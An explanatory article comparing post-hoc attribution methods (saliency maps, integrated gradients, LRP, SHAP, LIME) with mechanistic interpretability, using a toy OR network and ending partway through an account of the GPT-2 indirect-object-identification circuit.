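# Mechanistic interpretability compared with saliency maps and post-hoc explainable AI

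## Two traditions of explaining a neural network

Post-hoc explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability are two ways of explaining what a trained neural network does. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the model is trained. Usually the procedure scores each part of the input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a column of a loan application, by how much it contributed to one output. Sometimes it produces a simpler model that imitates the network and that people can read instead. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse engineer the network's computation in terms of its internal parts.

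Both traditions exist because nobody writes the program that a neural network runs. Engineers choose the examples, the architecture and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the error is low. The procedure produces no explanation of what the numbers do.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a deep network is a stack of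 layers in which each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs.

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers often prefer to explain a logit rather than a probability, because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the logit for "cat" has fallen.

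A gradient lists, for each number in a set, how fast a result changes when that number changes slightly. Training relies on the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, which shows which way to move each weight to reduce the error. The same calculus gives the gradient of a logit with respect to every input pixel or internal activation in a single backward pass through the network.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and updates those lists layer by layer. An attention head is a component that computes how much each token should draw on each earlier token and copies information from the earlier tokens accordingly.

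### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too big to hold in the head, so it helps to have one that isn't. The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

All the weights into the hidden neurons are 1, and h2 has a bias of −1. The output adds h1 and subtracts h2, so the gradient of y is 1 with respect to h1 and −1 with respect to h2. On the four binary inputs the values are:

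| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which makes this a network for logical OR.

Researchers in the two traditions would explain the network's output on the input (1, 1) differently. A researcher working on input attribution wants to know which inputs mattered for this output, and answers with one score for x1 and one for x2. Since the network treats the two inputs alike, a sensible method should give them equal scores. A researcher working on mechanisms wants to know what computation produced the output, and answers by describing what each part does: h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 measures how far the count exceeds one, and the output subtracts that excess.

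A second network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), shows that these are different questions. Its single hidden neuron measures how far the sum of the inputs falls short of one. Its outputs match those of the first network on all four rows of the table and on every other pair of non-negative inputs. A method that looks only at inputs and outputs in that range must therefore explain both networks in the same way, even though one subtracts an excess and the other subtracts a shortfall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, makes the same point about large models, two of which can behave identically on a test while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

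Whether the difference matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone checking whether x2 influenced a decision may not need to know how the network subtracts. The method does matter for predicting the output on untried inputs, because the two networks can give different outputs when an input is negative. At x1 = −1, x2 = 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −1.

### What post-hoc explanations were for

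The demand for explainable AI came largely from people who had to use a model's decisions or answer for them. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the field as a response to companies and researchers who wanted to interpret and validate neural networks so that others could trust them, especially in areas such as law and medicine. A loan applicant rejected by a model wants to know why. A regulator wants to check that the decision did not rest on something the law forbids. A developer debugging an image classifier wants to know whether it recognises cows by the animal itself or by the grass in the background.

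A ranking of inputs is a natural explanation to offer all of these people, because it concerns one decision and uses terms they already know (income, age, this patch of the photograph). Some of the methods only need to query the model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka distinguish explainability, which answers "why?" about an output, from interpretability, which answers "how?" about the internal workings. They also class mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, which is literally correct, since researchers do it after training with tools that are not part of the model. Timing therefore doesn't separate the two traditions, but in practice "post-hoc explanation" mostly means input scores and imitation models.

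In computer vision before 2020, explaining a neural network mostly meant using saliency maps, which score parts of the input and show the scores as a heat map over the image. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) call gradient-based saliency the dominant interpretability method in vision during that period. They add that vision set the tone for machine learning as a whole at the time. Saphra had found that papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, were more than three times as likely to cite the main vision conference as any one of the main language conferences.

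Saphra and Wiegreffe say less about why saliency won, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. An image classifier's input is already a picture, so the score for each pixel can be laid over it and the result understood at a glance. The simplest version takes one backward pass, needs no retraining or list of concepts to look for, and works on any network that has gradients. Saliency is less convenient for text, and researchers who studied language models used it only occasionally. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, these researchers relied mainly on attention maps, studies of single neurons, the geometry of internal representations, and probing, which means training a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. Much of this resembles later work that researchers called mechanistic.

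### How "mechanistic interpretability" got its name

By the late 2010s, some researchers distrusted saliency maps, partly because some methods produced much the same map after experimenters replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain and then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in this context. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021.

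In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed serious study of individual neurons, and even individual weights, in one image classifier, InceptionV1. They called a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. One example is a neuron that responds to cars. Its incoming weights connect it to neurons for windows and wheels, and are arranged so that windows count towards a car near the top of the neuron's field of view and wheels count near the bottom. A saliency map of a car photograph might highlight the same windows and wheels, but it wouldn't show the rule about where each has to be, because that rule is in the weights.

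Olah has explained several times why the term "mechanistic interpretability" was introduced. In two social-media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Olah recalled coining it to distinguish the work on circuits from other research of around 2018, "notably saliency maps". Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps remarked during a walk, as a matter of plain fact, that "all interpretability is bullshit". This prompted Olah to seek a label that would get such people to see that circuits were different and take a second look.

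The second part of the motive would apply even if saliency maps were reliable. In a November 2024 interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah grants that a principled saliency method might reveal what was important to the model, but says it would not reveal which algorithms are running.

These are recollections, and people often make their reasons neater in hindsight, but slides from 2020 are consistent with them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk for that year's main computer-vision conference, Olah asked whether anyone can reverse engineer a neural network and observed that interpretability research generally doesn't aim to. By then, the team thought it understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well.

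Reverse engineering soon became the official description. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the Circuits thread, compared understanding a network to reverse engineering a large compiled program, with the weights as the compiled instructions. In December 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, defined mechanistic interpretability as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", which Saphra and Wiegreffe identify as the first explicit definition. The paper likened this to a programmer trying to turn a complicated binary file back into source code that people can read. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic, where Olah had also moved.

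The analogy is fairly exact. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) matches the network's weights to the compiled binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and a layer's activations to the program's state at a given moment. Neurons, or combinations of neurons, correspond to variables. Unlike ordinary software, a neural network never had source code written by a person, so the researcher has to produce a readable version for the first time. Olah compared the difficulty to reverse engineering the Linux kernel with no prior knowledge of it, and guessed that any interesting real network would be harder.

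### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

People soon used the term in ways that did not fit the definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses, two about methods and two about people.

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network. A causal mechanism is a function that takes some of the model's variables as causes and yields others as effects, and the variables have to include intermediate ones between input and output. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a language model continue "ABABA" with "B": working with other heads, it finds an earlier "A" and attends to what came after it. Testing a model only through its inputs and outputs falls outside this sense. So does merely observing that some activation tends to be high when some property is present. (A few researchers want a stricter standard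 still, a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would fail it, since they leave out how the model recognises the repeating pattern to begin with.)

In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals counts as mechanistic, whether or not it is causal. In the OR network, for example, recording h2 on the four binary inputs shows that it is active only on (1, 1), which is enough for the broad sense. The narrow technical sense requires an intervention, such as forcing h2 to 0 on that input and finding that y rises from 1 to 2. This shows that h2 lowers y on that input, which the recordings alone could not establish.

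The forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* warns newcomers that "mech interp" once meant reverse engineering and now covers any use of weights or activations to understand, explain or predict behaviour. The earlier sense is now called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One commenter on the post found it perverse to call work mechanistic when it has nothing to do with mechanisms.

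The narrow cultural sense covers whatever comes out of the community that formed around the Circuits work. Many of its members arrived through concern about the risks of advanced AI and at first shared results mostly on blogs and forums. A paper is mechanistic in this sense because of who wrote it, which can lead to odd classifications. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines the field by what sounds like a technical criterion, reverse engineering networks from their weights to algorithms that humans can interpret. The guide counts activation patching as mechanistic, a technique that swaps in the activation a component has on a different, chosen input and measures how the output changes. But Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it doesn't count the paper it credits with the technique, which used it to edit facts stored in a language model.

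Finally, in its broad cultural sense, the term covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this use spread partly because students and funders were looking for mechanistic work, which gave established researchers an incentive to adopt the label. Some of those researchers had complained that the newcomers overlooked or repeated their earlier results.

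Several recent definitions again emphasize causes. Barez and colleagues require an analysis to examine the model's internals and support causal claims through interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Only the narrow technical sense makes a comparison with saliency maps worthwhile, because it specifies a kind of evidence that a method either supplies or does not. The broad technical sense would include a gradient taken at a hidden layer, and the two cultural senses would make the comparison one between groups of authors. From here on, "mechanistic interpretability" has the narrow technical sense unless otherwise specified.

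## Explaining an output by scoring inputs or fitting a simpler model

An input attribution gives each input a number for how much it mattered to one output. That number can measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, or contribution, which is how much of the output is due to the input's actual value.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a forecast of someone's capital in ten years: 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums in two investments. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the forecast in the first investment and $10 in the second, so the sensitivities are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. Explaining where the total comes from requires the contributions,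 which also depend on how much is in each investment. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

In a linear model like this one, an input's contribution is its slope times its value. In a neural network, the slope changes with the input, so the methods differ in which slopes they use. Contributions are also measured against a baseline, a reference value that represents the input's absence. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image. For the OR network, y = h1 − h2, the baseline is (0, 0), and the output to explain is y = 1 at (1, 1).

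### Scores from gradients

The simplest score is the gradient of the output f with respect to the input:

score of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps of this kind for image classifiers. They show the gradient's absolute value, so they mark where a small change would affect the output but not in which direction. In the OR network, raising either input slightly at (1, 1) raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels these increases, so the gradient is 0 for both inputs. That is correct, since the output is flat there, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 and not 0.

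Gradient times input turns the slope into an estimate of contribution:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

It works for the investments. In the OR network it is 1 × 0 = 0 for both inputs.

Integrated gradients get past the flat spot by averaging the gradient over all the points between the baseline and the input. For a baseline x′, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define

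score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, adding up 20 to 300 gradients along the line is usually accurate enough. In the OR network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). Until α reaches 0.5 the inputs sum to less than one, h2 is off, and the gradient is 1. After that it is 0. The average is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5, and together the scores account for the whole rise of the output from 0 to 1.

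Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing up the output itself, layer by layer. In a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron j distributes its relevance Rⱼ over the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ)

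Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and bⱼ is the bias of j. A tiny term in the denominator prevents division by zero. At (1, 1), the output of 1 splits into 2 for h1 and −1 for h2. The 2 from h1 becomes 1 for each input, and the −1 from h2 becomes −1 for each input, so both inputs end up with 0. LRP assigns the remaining 1 to h2's bias. Gradient times input gives the same scores here, and Ancona and colleagues prove that it always equals this version of LRP when ReLU is the network's only non-linearity.

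Guided Backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, alters the gradient calculation at every ReLU. Let z be the number that enters the ReLU on the forward pass and g the gradient that arrives on the backward pass. The ordinary gradient calculation passes g on if z is positive and otherwise passes on 0. Guided Backpropagation, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, also discards negative backward signals:

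signal passed on = g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

This gives cleaner pictures, but it is hard to say what the scores measure. At (1, 1) the gradient arriving at h2 is −1, so the rule discards it. This leaves only the path through h1, and each input scores 1. But raising either input slightly doesn't change the output, and the scores sum to 2 even though the output rose by only 1 from the baseline. On the other OR network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the same rule gives both inputs a score of 0, although the two networks have identical outputs everywhere near (1, 1).

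*Grad-CAM* (2016) scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network consists of several coarse grids of activations, each laid out like the image. Write Aₖ(p) for the activation of grid k at position p. Grad-CAM gives each grid one weight, its average gradient, and then adds the grids up:

wₖ = average over p of ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

score of p = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ(p))

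The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The OR network has no grid of positions, so Grad-CAM doesn't apply to it.

### Shapley values

Another approach is to remove inputs and see what happens. In the OR network, setting either input to 0 on its own leaves the output at 1, so removing inputs one at a time gives both a score of 0. Each input is dispensable only because the other is there. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by adding the inputs one by one in every possible order. An input's score is the average change in the output when it arrives. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, the formula is

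score of xᵢ = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, s is the size of S, and n is the total number of inputs. The factor with factorials is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The OR network's two inputs, x1 and x2, can be added in only two orders. Whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each input's average contribution is 0.5. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets of inputs to evaluate, so programs sample them or use shortcuts.

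### Linear surrogates

A surrogate model reproduces the network's outputs with something simpler. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate around one input. It first describes the input by on/off features that a person can recognise, such as whether a word is present or whether a patch of the image is visible. It then switches off random selections of these features, records the model's output f(z) for each altered version z, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

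Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between z and the original input x, so π gives closer versions more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ω penalizes complexity, for example by capping the number of words. When g is linear, its coefficients are the scores.

For the OR network, an ordinary least-squares fit to all four binary inputs, with equal weights and no penalty, gives

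g = 0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2

The surrogate predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25 where the network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. Its R-squared is 2/3, so it accounts for two thirds of the variation in the outputs. With LIME's weights, the scores depend on σ. They fall to about 0.27 each for straight-line distance and σ = 1. As σ shrinks further, they approach 0, which is also the score the gradient gives.

LIME can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader can see that this is a bad sign without knowing how the classifier combines its inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that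 there may be no faithful linear surrogate for a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits. Someone who wants to hide what drives a model's decisions can also build the model so that its surrogate explanations look harmless.

SHAP and LIME are closely related. Lundberg and Lee show that a LIME-style regression yields Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights, which are infinite when all the features are on and when all are off. In the OR network, these weights force the surrogate to be exact at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The resulting surrogate, 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, has an error of 0.5 on each of the other two inputs.

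### Different answers to different questions

| Method | Scores for x1 and x2 | Question about the output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | What would a tiny increase in this input do? |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | What would this input contribute if the current slope held all the way to zero? |
| LRP | 0, 0 | What share does this input receive when the output is divided backwards, with biases taking a share too? |
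| Removing one input | 0, 0 | What would happen without this input, with the other kept? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | What share of the rise comes from this input if both grow together from the baseline? |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | What does this input add on average, over all orders of arrival? |
| Equal-weight linear surrogate | 0.5, 0.5 | How steeply does the best linear fit to the four inputs rise with this input? |
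| Guided Backpropagation | 1, 1 | What would the gradient be if each ReLU dropped negative backward signals? |

Each number is a correct answer to the question beside it. Users make mistakes when they treat it as the answer to a different question, for example when they conclude from the zeros in the first row that the inputs had nothing to do with the output.

### The case from axioms

One way to choose among the methods is to list the properties a good attribution should have and look for a method that has them all. Sundararajan and colleagues took this route because they couldn't think of an experiment that would tell a bad attribution method apart from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. Their main axioms are:

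- Completeness: the scores add up to f(input) − f(baseline).
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Dummy: an input that the function doesn't depend on scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same outputs on all inputs receive the same scores.
- Symmetry: inputs that play the same role, and have the same values in the input and in the baseline, score the same.

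The plain gradient violates completeness. At (2, 0) in the OR network, x1 alone has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient gives x1 a score of 0 because the output is flat there. LRP violates implementation invariance because it redistributes relevance through each layer by a rule that depends on how the network is built.

By a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, only path methods always satisfy the first four axioms. A path method adds up gradients along some route from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that also respects symmetry. But Shapley values, which average over several routes, also satisfy all five axioms. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree at (1, 1), but at (1, 3) integrated gradients give 0.25 and 0.75, while Shapley values still give 0.5 each. For a similar case, Sundararajan and colleagues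 call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Implementation invariance also sets this work apart from mechanistic interpretability. It suits methods that divide credit among inputs, because the credit shouldn't depend on accidents of training. But it requires those methods to disregard how the network computes its output, which is what a mechanistic explanation describes.

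The argument for SHAP uses three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores, plus a constant for the output with no inputs present, to add up to the actual output. Missingness requires an absent input to have a score of zero. Consistency requires that an input's score not fall when the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same, whichever other inputs are present. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three properties, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness again from restated versions of them.

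The uniqueness holds only once v(S) is fixed, and a network can't run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over the data, given the values of the inputs in S. If the four combinations of two binary inputs are equally common, the OR network's average output is 0.75, and learning that either input is 1 raises it to 1. The scores at (1, 1) are then 0.125 each, not 0.5. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare many definitions of v(S) and find that they give very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a justification. Some definitions give credit to inputs the model never uses. Suppose a model's output is x1, but x2 always equals x1 in the data. Knowing x2 then predicts the output as well as knowing x1, so x2 gets half the credit.

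*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives another odd case. If a model multiplies d independent inputs that each average zero, every input scores exactly 1/d of the output, whether its value is large or small. These scores are correct because the product averages zero until the last input is known, and each input is equally likely to be last. But they don't help someone find the input with the most influence.

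### What complete and linear scores cannot predict

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score near zero to mean that the input makes no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores that are both complete and linear don't in general support either inference. The proof requires linearity only for models that are sums of one-input functions, where each input's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

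An example with one input, using the baseline 0 and the input x = 1, shows why. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), regardless of the model's values in between. The model f(x) = x has a score of 1 and is rising at x = 1. The model f(x) = 4x − 6 × ReLU(x − 0.5) also has a score of 1, but it rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and is falling at x = 1. A loan applicant who saw only the score couldn't tell whether to raise or lower x. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs.

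The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the small interval around the input that the user cares about, as a black image or a training set almost always does. Second, the class of possible models must include models with any local behaviour the user wants to distinguish, continued by two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the scores at one input. The user's success rate on each kind is the chance of a correct verdict on the model of that kind that is hardest to judge. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

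This is a claim about worst-case models, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than chance on images. The failures are therefore not limited to contrived models, although the tabular networks were small and the image networks were standard classifiers of modest size.

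Despite the theorem, the gradient is fully reliable for small enough changes, and all the usual methods work if the model is linear. For larger changes, a user can change the input and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. This check would catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The theorem shows that knowing how an output divides up isn't the same as knowing what would change it, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients or SHAP divide up the output wrongly.

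*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more broadly that a single local explanation gives no tangible information about a complex model's decision function unless the developer also asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. For example, the gradient of 0 at (1, 1) is accurate, but a user can't tell from it that the OR network's output starts to fall once the inputs sum to less than one.

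### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw scores weren't comparable between methods, so they counted it as disagreement when the methods gave different top features, ordered the features differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

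Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed strongly with each other. So did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure contribution, but the two pairs disagreed. Agreement also depended on the size of the features. On images, LIME and SHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

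In an online study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations. They chose SHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradient times input in 7%, often because of a method's theory or publication date, or because an explanation matched their intuition. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them, comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

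*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives the best account of why the methods disagree. It shows that eight popular methods all find the linear model g that minimises the average error against f over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the measure of error. SmoothGrad samples the neighbourhood by adding random noise of a fixed width to the input, and the gradient is the limit as that width shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients use the line from zero to the input. All three fit g to the slopes of f. LIME, SHAP and removing one input at a time switch features on and off, and fit g to the outputs of f.

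Han and colleagues also prove that if f isn't linear, a linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other (a "no free lunch" theorem). For any linear g, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the OR network's outputs sum to 1 on the first pair and 2 on the second. The four errors have to make up that difference of 1, so at least one is 0.25 or more. A user therefore has to decide which changes to the input are of interest, and choose the neighbourhood to match, before choosing a method. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't fit the scheme, so it can't be used to judge when to trust them.

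### Language models

For a language model, the inputs are tokens, and each generated token is a separate output with its own set of scores. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation network and got sensible results. The method attributed the German "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". Their baseline replaced each token's list of numbers with zeros, which don't correspond to any actual word. Exact Shapley values are impractical for long prompts, since 100 tokens would require evaluating 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

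The basic methods have changed little since then. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group input attribution methods by whether they perturb inputs, take gradients or fit linear approximations. The representative methods they list all date from 2022 or earlier.

### How the inputs combine

Suppose a user has settled on a question, a baseline and a method, and the scores are correct. They still don't show how the network combines its inputs. Consider three networks at (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0):

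- OR: y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- AND: y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- Average: y = (x1 + x2)/2

All three networks output 1, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input a score of 0.5 in every case. But either input alone is enough to produce the 1 in the first network, both are necessary in the second, and each independently adds 0.5 in the third.

A better formula for the scores would not fix this. In the OR network, removing either input alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. To match the effect of every removal, the scores would each have to be 0 and also add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they compare can match removals of every size only if the model behaves linearly. One number per input cannot represent an interaction between inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion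 that they have not addressed such interactions or "the logic employed by the network".

A user could distinguish more of these networks by combining methods. The gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for OR, 1 for AND and 0.5 for the average, so using it together with integrated gradients distinguishes these three networks. The combination still doesn't distinguish the two OR networks, whose outputs match on every pair of non-negative inputs.

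## Explaining a network by its internal mechanism

An explanation of how a network combines its inputs has to cover what happens between the input and the output. Researchers who attempt such explanations use the terms "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism".

A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but more often a particular combination of neurons does, called a direction. Confusingly, researchers also use "feature" for the neuron or direction itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing, as philosophers do, between a vehicle (the direction inside the network) and its content (the curve in the image).

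A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that carries out a particular task. Its nodes can be features, neurons or attention heads, and its edges are the connections through which they affect one another. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of science, define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A circuit is therefore only half of a mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call the halves the "where" (the circuit) and the "what" (the algorithm it runs), and link them with a mapping that matches activations to the algorithm's variables.

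A complete mechanistic explanation would identify the network's parts, describe what each one computes and how they connect, and correctly predict the network's output on untested inputs.

### The mechanism of the OR network

The OR network, y = h1 − h2, is small enough for a finished explanation. For non-negative inputs, subtracting the excess (h2) from the sum (h1) gives

y = min(x1 + x2, 1)

so the network computes a sum capped at 1. At (0.3, 0.3), h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 0, which predicts y = 0.6. At (2, 2), h1 is 4 and h2 is 3, which predicts y = 1. Running the network confirms both.

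The description "it computes OR" also fits the four binary inputs, but it fails at (0.3, 0.3), where the network outputs 0.6. OR can output only 0 or 1, whatever threshold separates "off" from "on".

The other OR network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), computes the same capped sum on non-negative inputs, so the capped sum doesn't fully describe the mechanism either. An intervention distinguishes the two networks. In the first, forcing h2 to 0 at (2, 2) raises the output from 1 to 4, as expected. In the second, the only hidden neuron is already 0 at (2, 2), so forcing it to 0 changes nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "explanatory faithfulness" when an explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer. This is stronger than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only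 the same outputs.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

GPT-2 small is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and tried to explain how the model does it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

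A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this:

1. At the word after the first "John", previous token heads record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, which they can match because of the record from step 1. Both kinds of head write out the position of the first "John".
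3. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy this information. Their output shifts the attention of the name mover heads away from "John".
4. The name mover heads, also at the final word, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

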